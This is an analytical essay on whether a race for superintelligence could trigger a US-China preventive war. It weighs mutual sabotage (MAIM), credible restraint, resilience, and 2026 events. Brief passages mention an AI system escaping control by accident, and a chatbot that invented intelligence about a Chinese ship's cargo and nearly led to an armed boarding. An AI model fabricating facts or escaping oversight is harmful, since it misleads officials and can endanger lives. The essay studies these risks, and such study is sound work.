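The argument for speed is weaker than the argument for visibility. Shortening the uncertain period lowers the total risk of war only if the annual risk doesn't rise too much. A 0.5% annual risk adds up to about 7% over fifteen years, while a 3% annual risk adds up to about 9% over three. Brundage worries about corner-cutting, which is a reason to expect a higher annual risk. He notes that outside testing before a release now lasts days or weeks, whereas companies sometimes used to hold models back for many months. This is evidence about companies' safety practices, not about war, but governments in a hurry might also cut corners.

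A faster race may also be more secretive. Kreps accepts that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that hides it, and that China might prefer secrecy. She hopes that states will disclose their progress in small, verifiable steps, but in a close race even small disclosures can hurt the state that makes them.

Clear information should reduce wars that start from misjudgement, but it can also increase the temptation to attack by showing a government when to act. In the table above, a state that knows it is six months behind would gain 46 points by attacking. If it thinks it is equally likely to be six months behind or six months ahead, its expected gain is the average of 46 and 22, or 34 points. If the expected harm from attacking were 40 points, the state would attack only if it knew it was six months behind. But if the uncertain state were actually three years behind, learning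 the truth would make attacking less attractive.

Kreps also considers the possibility that governments will trust flawed simulations. If two rivals used similar systems, the systems might make the same mistakes, and agreeing on a wrong prediction wouldn't help the rivals avoid a crisis.

### Lead against magnitude

The next table combines the lead with magnitude. Its entries are reasoning from the models and from bargaining theory, not observed behaviour.

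| | Modest magnitude | Extreme magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| **Small lead** | Hardly anyone. Winning the race would change little, and the other side would soon catch up. | Either side, because a short delay could decide who wins. Hope of winning and fear of a similar attack in return are the main restraints. |
| **Large lead** | Perhaps the leader, if AI makes it overconfident in an existing dispute. The laggard has little reason to fight over AI. | The laggard, if it expects permanent domination and thinks an attack would cause a long enough delay. Later, the leader, if it expects to lose its monopoly. |

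A small lead has little effect on the risk of war. If AI shifts the chance of winning by only 5 percentage points and the two sides' combined losses from a war would equal 20% of the stakes, even a permanent lead doesn't justify a preventive attack. The leader may also find its advantage hard to use. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, Matan Chorev of RAND argues that major powers will struggle to turn advantages in AI into geopolitical dominance, partly because they will still depend on others for resources and markets.

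If AI is extremely disruptive, even a close race is dangerous. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) predicts that tensions will rise whether one country or both achieve AGI, although it also identifies a shared interest in avoiding an unwanted war. Sabotage is also most likely to change the winner when the race is close. A close race is not necessarily the most likely to end in war, however, because fear of being sabotaged in return might restrain both governments.

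An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a large one. So even if the United States is only months ahead of China, Chinese leaders might fear the domination that the table associates with a large lead. Their best chance to attack would come before the gap widened. A forecaster therefore has to estimate both the current lead and how large leaders expect it to become.

The risk of war probably doesn't rise steadily with the lead. If AI is extremely disruptive, the laggard may become more likely to attack as the lead first grows, because it has more to fear, and then less likely once an attack can no longer close the gap. The risk could rise again if the leader builds AGI and uses force to protect its monopoly, although a big enough advantage might also let the leader get its way without fighting.

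There is little evidence for any part of this pattern. The models depend on payoffs that their creators chose, and the extensions here use invented numbers. The American nuclear monopoly ended without a great-power war, but that is only one case. The claim that attacks become less useful once the lead is much longer than the delay they cause is more likely to hold, because it requires only the plausible assumption that an extra year matters most in a close race. How governments would respond to that incentive is far less certain.

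## Threatening sabotage or showing restraint: two ways to prevent a war over superintelligence

Whether a state attacks a rival's AI programme depends partly on policy, so governments could change the chance of war without changing how powerful AI becomes. Under **Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)**, each state threatens to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the others through superintelligence. Under a policy of **restraint**, the leading state tries to convince its rivals that it would not use its superiority to destroy them. Under RAND's **AGI Rideout** strategy, a country prepares to survive the transition to AGI whoever is ahead.

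### How mutual sabotage would work

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former Google CEO, and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a rival on the verge of superintelligence threatens a state's survival, because the rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it controls its system, and the system itself may do the damage if the rival loses control. They conclude that the threatened state will try to disable the rival's project rather than wait.

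Hendrycks and his co-authors think that states would sabotage rivals' AI projects anyway, and they want to turn the threat of sabotage into a stable deterrent. A worried state would start with covert interference in a rival's training runs. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down.

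The clearest trigger they propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence, leaving rivals time to act. They see MAIM as a temporary arrangement until states can agree on inspections.

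The name MAIM recalls mutually assured destruction (MAD), but under MAD a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM it threatens to stop a rival's project before it succeeds. MAIM can therefore work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged its project. The logic is close to Debs and Monteiro's model of nuclear programmes, in which a state doesn't build a weapon if its rival would see the programme and attack it.

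For MAIM to work, states have to see what their rivals are building, share a rough understanding of what would provoke sabotage, and have sabotage that is effective. They also have to expect only limited retaliation, or they won't be willing to act. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 10 to a state, a failed project would cost it 1, and holding back is worth nothing. If s is the chance that a rival stops the project, racing is worth

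10(1 − s) − s,

which is negative only if s is above about 91%. Suppose the rival has an 80% chance of noticing the project in time, an 80% chance of being willing to act if it notices, and an 80% chance of succeeding if it acts. Then s is only 51%, and the state races. Each of the three would have to be about 97% to deter it. MAIM assumes that superintelligence is immensely valuable, and the more valuable it is, the more reliable the sabotage has to be.

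### Can a rival see the project and stop it?

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAD depends on a clear trigger, a nuclear attack, and that MAIM has no equivalent. Oscar Delaney's article for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, explains that a country could exploit this by enlarging its data centres and training runs gradually, so that no single increase ever seemed worth a war.

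*Refining MAIM* (2025) comes from MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent advanced AI altogether. It argues that a state can't forbid progress towards a recursion without also forbidding a lot of ordinary progress, because a model that is better at programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers often can't predict what their next model will do, and they can make it more capable after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the threat of sabotage will give states leverage to demand inspections, but MIRI points out that this is circular, because a state may need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

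Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they would use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never defined "sufficiently", and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This example supports using vague threats to deter events that everyone can see, such as a blackout, but a training run that leads to superintelligence may look like any other.

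The two sides also disagree about how much damage sabotage could do. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are very vulnerable because the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily built underground, most laboratories have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. MIRI counters that developers can restore a saved copy of a model if someone corrupts it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

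A state that only wants to preserve a balance of power may not need to hit hundreds of targets, though, because holding back the leading project is enough. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. The sample is small, and it counts against the idea that sabotage could stop superintelligence. But slowing both sides might still keep either from getting far ahead.

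### Would China attack, and would the United States back down?

To judge whether MAIM describes what will really happen, Delaney divides it into three premises, taking the United States as the leader. He puts the chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence at about 70%. Given that, he thinks there is a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. Given both, he thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25%. (He describes the premises as largely independent, but the calculation doesn't require this, because the second and third figures are already conditional.)

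China may not believe that an American lead in AI threatens it. According to Delaney, more influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. China might also expect to catch up quickly by copying or stealing American systems. For any preventive attack, the shift in power has to be slow enough for the rival to notice in time and fast enough to alarm it. MAIM therefore works best if the critical period lasts months or years.

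Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies and cyber commands don't need their leaders to believe in superintelligence, because preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is already their job. That is a good reason to expect the means of sabotage to exist, but a political leader still has to order an attack that could start a war, and that decision depends partly on what the leader believes about superintelligence.

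Delaney's figures also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China does serious damage and the United States doesn't back down. This is the outcome most likely to lead to a great-power war, although Washington might move its projects to protected sites instead. If, hypothetically, one in ten such confrontations became a war, MAIM would contribute about 1.7 percentage points to the risk. The true contribution could be larger, because an attack that delayed American AI by only three months wouldn't satisfy Delaney's second premise but could still start a war. Washington might also ignore the threats until it was too late, because, as Delaney notes, China has a history of issuing "final warnings" that came to nothing.

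A threat to stop a project might not deter anyone even if it were believable. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. A threatened state might as well keep going and hope the attack fails. A saboteur could solve this problem by threatening further punishment. In the example above, if the builder lost 10 instead of 1 by failing, a 50% chance of being stopped would be enough to deter it. But the punishment would have to fall on something other than the AI project, and MIRI warns that this kind of deterrence is far more dangerous because it carries a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

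Hendrycks and Khoja think that MAIM would be useful even if a state kept racing. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, might avoid the riskiest methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. They also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. If states had no understanding of what provokes sabotage, a frightened one might attack earlier and with less warning. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even choose all-out preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' systems.

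This defence is convincing if leaders already fear a rival's superintelligence, but much less so if they don't, because governments would then be preparing to attack each other over a danger that hadn't worried them before. Mazarr also objects that the Cold War was stable because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on each side's AI remaining vulnerable to a first strike.

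MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, for example at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them in data centres. Foreign governments could monitor these far more easily than a recursion, and there would be more time for sabotage to work. But countries would have to give up or delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### How a leading state might promise restraint

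Hendrycks and Khoja briefly dismiss reassurance because they think an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not comfort Russia. Patell and Guest ask what would make such a promise believable. They assume the United States might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to let it impose its will on all other states, and look for ways it could show that it would not use this advantage to threaten another country's survival.

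Two problems make this harder than an ordinary diplomatic promise. One is the commitment problem, which is severe here because penalties that seem large today might mean little to a much more powerful United States. The other is that a country's intentions can change, because voters elect new leaders and because leaders who are moderate today might behave differently once they could dominate everyone.

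Patell and Guest adapt a formal model from Fearon in which the leader may be restrained or aggressive and its rival doesn't know which. An aggressive leader gains V by exploiting its advantage, but loses m if it had promised not to, so it keeps its promise only if m is at least V. The usual penalties for breaking a promise look too small, since American voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary if it benefits their country, and other states may no longer be able to punish the leader.

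In this model, a leader can't prove its good intentions by spending money. Suppose it would lose 20 in a preventive war, would gain 50 by exploiting its advantage, and can avoid the war by spending 10 now. A restrained leader would spend the 10 to avoid losing 20, and an aggressive leader would do the same because it expects to end up with 40. The rival sees the same spending either way, so it can't tell which type it faces. But if the leader would forfeit 60 by breaking a promise not to exploit its advantage, even an aggressive leader would keep the promise.

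An **escrow** could provide such a penalty. The United States might keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control, use them remotely, and lose them if it attacked. But the penalty would have to grow with the American economy, and a state powerful enough to crush its rivals might be able to take the chips back by force.

**Foreclosure guarantees** would make exploitation difficult or impossible instead of penalizing it. For example, American AI systems might lack certain dangerous capabilities, or refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. Developers can't yet make AI refuse requests reliably, and rivals would need to know that no secret data centre was training a system without these limits. An AI that only did peaceful research might still discover something the armed forces could turn into a weapon, or help to build a successor without such limits.

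Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and mechanisms that would disable a country's own military data centres if it struck first. Either system would have to identify correctly who had attacked whom, and both sides would have reasons to falsify the evidence. An enemy that could fake evidence of an American first strike might switch off American defences. Patell and Guest accept that the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

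Some weaker measures are available sooner. The government could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how American AI should behave, limit the secrecy around weapons developed with AI, and require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. The wording of the consultation requirement would matter. An earlier bill covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, and a strike by AI-enabled weapons might meet neither condition.

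### Why uncertain rivals are easier to reassure

Patell and Guest think it would be very difficult to reassure a rival that is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to exploit it. But real governments would probably be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to gain it, and whether it would use it to destroy them. A promise would then only have to reduce their fear enough to keep them from attacking.

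Suppose a rival would attack if it thought there was more than a 20% chance that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it against the rival. If the rival is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States would then use it, American promises have to lower that 60% to below 20%. Now suppose the rival sees only a 60% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60% chance that the United States will gain it if so. The overall chance that the advantage is used against the rival is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, and promises only have to lower the last factor from 60% to about 55%. If the rival also expects to catch up later, it needs to trust the promises only until then.

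But this uncertainty might disappear when it was most useful. Visible signs of an intelligence explosion would make rivals more confident that the advantage was possible and that the United States was about to gain it. In the example, if both probabilities rose to 90%, the last factor would have to fall to about 25%. A government that wanted to rely on restraint would therefore have to establish its credibility before its AI looked decisive.

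Delaney doubts that anything the United States does beforehand could bind it afterwards, but he argues that restraint might still hold because crushing China could have drawbacks even for a state that was sure to win. It would divert resources from an economy that AI was making much richer, sacrifice trade, and perhaps expose American cities to any Chinese nuclear weapons that survived. These drawbacks lower V, so a smaller penalty for breaking the promise would be enough to make the United States keep it.

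### Surviving instead of winning

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout relies on resilience rather than on winning the race or slowing AI down. Their priority is to avoid disaster, whatever course AI takes, while keeping as many options as possible open for later leaders. They also propose ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. These matter for American behaviour as well as China's, because a US government that expected to withstand Chinese AGI would have less reason to attack China to prevent it.

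Mazarr proposes something similar in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other's progress closely, and keep investing so that neither falls far behind. Most of his plan concerns resilience, including dispersed and protected data centres, spare capacity, and infrastructure that keeps working during an attack. He wants each country to be sure it could retaliate, as the superpowers were in the Cold War.

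His argument assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and at different times in different fields, so that no single advance gives one country control over the other. If he is wrong, resilience may not be enough, because spare data centres would help a country recover from sabotage but wouldn't defend it against a rival that could disarm its nuclear forces.

### What each proposal does to the motive for attack

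The table applies the rough condition for a preventive attack, e × q × L > C, to the three proposals. (L is the loss if the rival uses its advantage, q the chance that it does, e the share of the expected loss that an attack would prevent, and C the cost of attacking.)

| Proposal | What it changes | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Keeps e high and C low for sabotage, so that a rival expects an attack and doesn't build superintelligence | The rival builds it anyway, or a false alarm leads to an attack and then to war |
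| Restraint | Lowers q | New rules for AI weapons suggest that the leader expects to have decisive ones, which raises the rival's estimate of L |
| AGI Rideout | Lowers e for an attacker, and L for the state that adopts it | A rival attacks before the protection is ready, or sees it as cover for a bid for dominance |

Restraint seems the least likely of the three to start a war by itself, because it doesn't require anyone to attack or prepare to attack. Patell and Guest recognise the danger listed in the table but think it is small, because a change in the rules is only weak evidence of a decisive weapon. They also worry that once the United States could bind itself, its adversaries might pressure it into making unreasonable promises.

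MAIM and AGI Rideout conflict directly. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM should want data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and less than the strongest possible cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what was happening and stop it without missiles. The supporter should also want China to worry more about a race to superintelligence. AGI Rideout would make the same facilities harder to damage. Research on verification would help both MAIM and restraint, because MAIM depends on detecting violations and restraint depends on proving compliance.

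Protecting AI projects against sabotage but not missiles could be worse than leaving them unprotected. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if the projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats to attack them with missiles. Suppose a rival's expected loss from American superintelligence, q × L, is 0.5. Sabotage would prevent half of that loss but cause other losses of 0.05, for a net gain of 0.2. Missiles would prevent 60% of it but cause other losses of 0.25, for a net gain of 0.05, so the rival would choose sabotage. If the United States then protected its data centres well enough that sabotage prevented only a tenth of the loss, sabotage would gain the rival nothing, and missiles would become its best option.

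The United States could avoid this by dispersing its data centres too. If missiles then prevented only 30% of the rival's expected loss of 0.5, they would save it 0.15. It would not attack, because it would lose 0.25 by using them. A credible promise of restraint could have the same effect without any dispersal. If the promise lowered the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.4, missiles would save the rival 0.24, slightly less than the 0.25 it would lose by using them.

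## The United States and China in 2026: the lead, the leaders' beliefs and the talk of strikes

Most forecasts of a war over AI focus on the United States and China. The United States is ahead in AI, so it has a lead to protect, and China might fear lasting domination. The strength of these motives depends partly on the size of the lead. It also depends on what each government thinks AI will do because, as RAND's study of preventive attack stresses, leaders act on the shift in power that they expect.

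### How far ahead is the United States?

The research group Epoch AI measures how many months Chinese AI models are behind American ones. It takes the best score a Chinese model has reached on a combined index of tests and works out how long ago an American model first reached it. In January 2026 it estimated that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen.

A lead in months can stay the same while the gap in capability grows. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every year. A rival seven months behind has about two thirds of the leader's capability. If the measure instead doubles every four months, a rival seven months behind has only 30%. An intelligence explosion would therefore make a lead of a few months matter much more, even if China fell no further behind in time.

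Two other estimates from 2026 are narrower. In May, Epoch estimated how far open models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones, which stay on their developers' servers. Most of the best Chinese models are open and most of the best American ones are closed, so this gap is a rough guide to the gap between the countries. But some open models are American, and a Chinese company could keep its best system to itself. The UK AI Security Institute's July estimate covers Chinese open models on cyber tasks. This is closer to what worries a defence ministry, but a model can be good at hacking and poor at research or planning, and tests of public models can't show what an army or intelligence service has built in secret.

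None of these comparisons measures national power. JPMorganChase's report *Beyond the Benchmarks* compares the two countries on models and software, but also on hardware, energy, policy, finance, military affairs, and AI's effects on society and the economy. According to the report, hardware is the clearest American advantage, but China has a growing edge in energy. A country with slightly worse models could still gain more from AI if it had the electricity to run more copies of them and the factories to use them in.

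The reason China is behind also matters. Anthropic blames a shortage of computing power. It thinks Chinese laboratories have world-class talent and have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in American export controls and by using the outputs of American models to imitate them. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it has an interest in tighter controls. In testimony to the House of Representatives' committee on China, Chan instead emphasised Chinese laboratories' efficiency. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, found a way for a model to relate the parts of a long text to each other with less computation, and other Chinese laboratories have adopted it. Alibaba and others also save memory by storing the numbers that make up a model less precisely.

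If China keeps up mainly by imitation, it will struggle to overtake the United States, and stricter controls could widen the gap. Chinese leaders would then have more reason to fear a permanent American advantage. If efficiency matters more, the controls will achieve less, and the Americans should worry about losing their lead.

In the earlier example of a race, a laggard about seven months behind would raise its chance of winning by about 46 percentage points if it could delay the leader by a year, which is close to the largest possible gain. But this gives Chinese leaders a reason to attack only if they believe that the winner will dominate the loser.

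### What Washington says and what it pays for

Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the United States is ahead of China and will stay there. Taken literally, the claim is close to the first premise of *The Manhattan Trap*. But he made it in September 2026 while rejecting calls to regulate AI, and a race with China is a convenient argument against regulation whether or not he expects AI to overturn the balance of power. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also stresses the need to slow geopolitical rivals, and his company benefits from policies that speed up American AI.

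Official American documents differ on how much is at stake. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, but according to NIPP, a hawkish American think tank, it mentions China only twice. NIPP (2026) also complains that the 2026 National Defense Strategy describes "a decent peace" with China as possible, on terms that both countries could accept. A government that expected AI to settle the rivalry for good might not write that, though governments also use strategy documents for diplomacy.

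Spending is better evidence of belief than speeches. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* reports that the federal government invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Private AI investment is now roughly as large a share of American GDP as the Manhattan Project was at its peak (about 0.4%). The federal figure is about 0.01% of GDP, though it understates the government's effort because it leaves out defence spending. Even so, the people who have bet heavily that AI will have large effects are mostly investors, who expect profits and don't decide whether to go to war.

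The export controls on advanced chips are the best evidence that some officials took AI very seriously, because the controls cost American companies sales and provoked China. But they also made sense for someone who cared only about ordinary military computing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the controls of October 2022 to a small group of officials and advisers, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. Important members of the Biden administration became more worried about AGI after ChatGPT appeared a month later.

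Judging by his decisions on chips, however, Trump probably does not think that coming second in AI would put the United States at China's mercy. In December 2025 he said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. These chips were much better than those Nvidia could previously sell to China. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology.

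The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that a winner-takes-all view of AI has taken hold among policymakers and most think tanks in Washington, and that this raises the risk of conflict with China, including over Taiwan. The essay is probably right about how people in Washington talk, but so far the talk has led mainly to chip controls, lighter regulation and faster adoption of AI. In RAND's exercise about a Chinese crash programme, participants also often recommended investing more, relaxing energy rules and giving American laboratories access to sensitive government data. All these measures are ways to compete harder, and none involves attacking China.

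### Is China racing to superintelligence?

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026) is the best single assessment. Its author, Jacob Stokes, is a former White House official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Stokes examines Chinese AI policy from four perspectives and concludes that it is a messy mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and it might never do so.

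Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) finds that China puts more weight on spreading AI through its economy under its AI Plus programme, and warns against describing the rivalry as a simple race. The programme's main targets are for adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

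This evidence is limited because a government with a secret superintelligence project would probably publish the same plans for factories and hospitals. A state that is behind also has a reason to play down the race. NIPP thinks China strongly favors international arms control on AI. Chinese leaders could favor it because they fear what AI might do, or because they want to slow a rival that is ahead of them.

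Still, the plans involve real money and officials' careers, so they are more than talk. They suggest that Chinese leaders expect AI to be very useful but don't expect the first AGI to decide everything. China has more reason to attack because it is behind, but its leaders seem less convinced than American leaders that being behind would be fatal. If so, a preventive war is unlikely for now. It would become more likely if a visible American breakthrough changed their minds, which could happen much faster than a change in industrial plans.

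### What Stokes proposes

*Superpowers and AGI* supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and examines what would follow for the United States and China. Like RAND's study, it is a conditional analysis, and it gives no probability of AGI or war. Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and AGI would have to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. These conditions might not always be met.

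He describes five mechanisms through which AGI could affect the rivalry:

1. faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
2. influence over the world's information;
3. new military capabilities;
4. misalignment or loss of control on a large scale;
5. the political effects that follow from these changes.

The first three can shift power from one state to another, and a motive for preventive war requires such a shift. Loss of control could harm China even if Washington had no hostile intentions, because an American system could escape by accident. An American promise of restraint would not reassure a Chinese government that feared this.

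Stokes also divides the future into four phases: first both states are pursuing AGI, then one is about to reach it, then only one has it, and finally both do. In RAND's terms, an attack to prevent a monopoly belongs to the second phase, and an attack to keep one belongs to the third. Stokes adds that the phases may blur together if AGI has no clear threshold or outsiders can't observe it. Then neither government would know which phase it was in, and a state might attack to prevent a monopoly that already existed.

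The proposals that attracted attention deal with the case where China is about to reach AGI first. Since the United States is ahead, China would probably need what Stokes calls a "surprise technological breakthrough". He wants the American government to study the full range of responses, from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and physical attacks. One option is to steal or reverse-engineer the Chinese technology, which he thinks China's own alleged theft of American secrets would justify. He notes, however, that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organised to collect technological secrets. Theft would close the gap without destroying anything, so it is probably the least likely of the hostile options to start a war.

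Stokes's report recommends a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, alongside diplomatic channels with China and better ways to track progress towards AGI. It includes preventive strikes among the possibilities, and at an online event on 3 September Stokes said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. TechRadar's headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, therefore has some basis, but it makes him sound like an advocate of bombing. The article quotes his view that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He describes physical attack as the last resort, the most dangerous option and the one with the greatest risk of escalation.

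That preparation could make war more or less likely. A government that has studied the problem may learn that a strike would achieve little. It may also find a strike easier to order, because the plans exist and officials have already agreed on what evidence would be enough.

The reaction in China was angry. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the state-run Global Times, called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It pointed out that Kurt Campbell, who helped to found CNAS, later coordinated Asia policy in the White House, and suggested that the idea could pass into official policy in the same way. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), objected that the proposal turned a technological hypothesis into a reason to attack civilian infrastructure. Both treat the report as a new and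 more violent form of American efforts to contain Chinese technology, and neither expresses fear of AGI itself.

Americans criticised the idea too. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called striking data centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness". TechRadar asked whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres, and how anyone could verify that China had AGI. The first question matters more for a forecast because the United States is ahead, so an argument that a trailing state may strike the leader currently applies better to China than to the United States.

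A think-tank report is weak evidence of what a government will do. It might have more effect on China's estimate of American intentions, since Global Times presented CNAS as close to official Washington. But the editorial also stressed that both countries are nuclear powers, which is a reminder of how dangerous an attack would be. The most likely effect is that China will do more to protect its data centres, which would make attacking them less useful. Frelinger and Mueller hope resilience will likewise make attacks on the United States less useful.

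### Data centres as wartime targets

Iran had already taken one step that Stokes considers when it attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March. The attacks showed that a state at war will strike commercial computing facilities, including ones in countries that are not its main enemy. TechRadar reports that they also knocked American warfighting capabilities offline, but it gives no details, so the military effect is uncertain.

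These attacks hardly change the probability of a war between the United States and China, but they make it more likely that both sides would hit data centres if one started. They might also matter for a preventive attack, because American companies plan to build very large AI data centres in the Gulf, and a rival might expect less retaliation for damaging a site there than for bombing one in Virginia. A leading state that puts more of its computing abroad gives a rival more opportunities for an attack that looks limited.

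### The Chinese ship

The United States and China reportedly came closest to fighting in 2026 after the US military used AI for a false intelligence report, an event unrelated to AGI. CNN broke the story in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Drawing on that investigation, Biddle (2026) argues in The Intercept article *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the technology world is too busy with imaginary catastrophes to notice a real one.

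According to CNN, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which circulated through the armed forces. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation.

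The second use of AI may have been as dangerous as the first, because officers are used to trusting documents in that format and nothing in the polished report showed that a chatbot had done the analysis.

Many articles repeated the story, including The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, but they all relied on CNN. The evidence is therefore one investigation with four anonymous sources, and nobody has confirmed it independently. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* notes that neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command where the intelligence originated has made an official statement. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst used. The claim that the episode "almost started a war" is one source's judgement.

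That judgement may be too strong. In 1993 American officials wrongly believed that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, and an inspection in a Saudi port, carried out with China's consent, found none. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, but the case shows that intelligence agencies made this kind of mistake long before chatbots, and that a confrontation over a ship need not lead to war.

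The incident involved military use of AI, not a contest for AI supremacy, so it has almost no bearing on the arguments about superintelligence and preventive attack. Its one indirect connection to them is that competition can lead armed forces to adopt AI before they know how to check it. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of CNN's report, relays officials' argument that the United States must not fall behind in adopting AI in case it has to fight China.

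How much the incident should raise a forecast depends on how often such errors occur. One of CNN's sources said there were other cases of AI tools inventing facts in intelligence work, and several said younger analysts were especially likely to trust the tools. Suppose one false report a year gets as far as this one, officials catch 90% of such reports, and 2% of the operations that go ahead lead to a great-power war. The added risk would be 1 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2% a year. If wider use of AI tripled the number of reports and officials caught only 80%, it would be 1.2% a year, more than the whole annual risk that Clare's method implies. The Pentagon wants to give AI tools to about three million people, so the number of errors could grow quickly unless checking improves too.

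### From the May summit to Shenzhen

At the start of the summer there was little sign of cooperation on AI, although Trump and Xi had discussed it in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In June, Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, still saw few signs of an arms-control agreement and thought the only limits on the race were financial and physical.

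The two presidents met again at the White House in September and agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Trump and Xi had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Trump administration prefers this name for AI in general, so its use doesn't show that either government expects machines far more capable than people.

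The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the dialogue as a way for the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Bessent hoped this would prevent misunderstandings, but said that neither side should have illusions about their differences. He expected Trump and Xi to advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. The presidents were also expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

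The dialogue could reduce the risk from private information. As described, though, it doesn't limit what either country may build or let either inspect the other, so it does little about the commitment problem.

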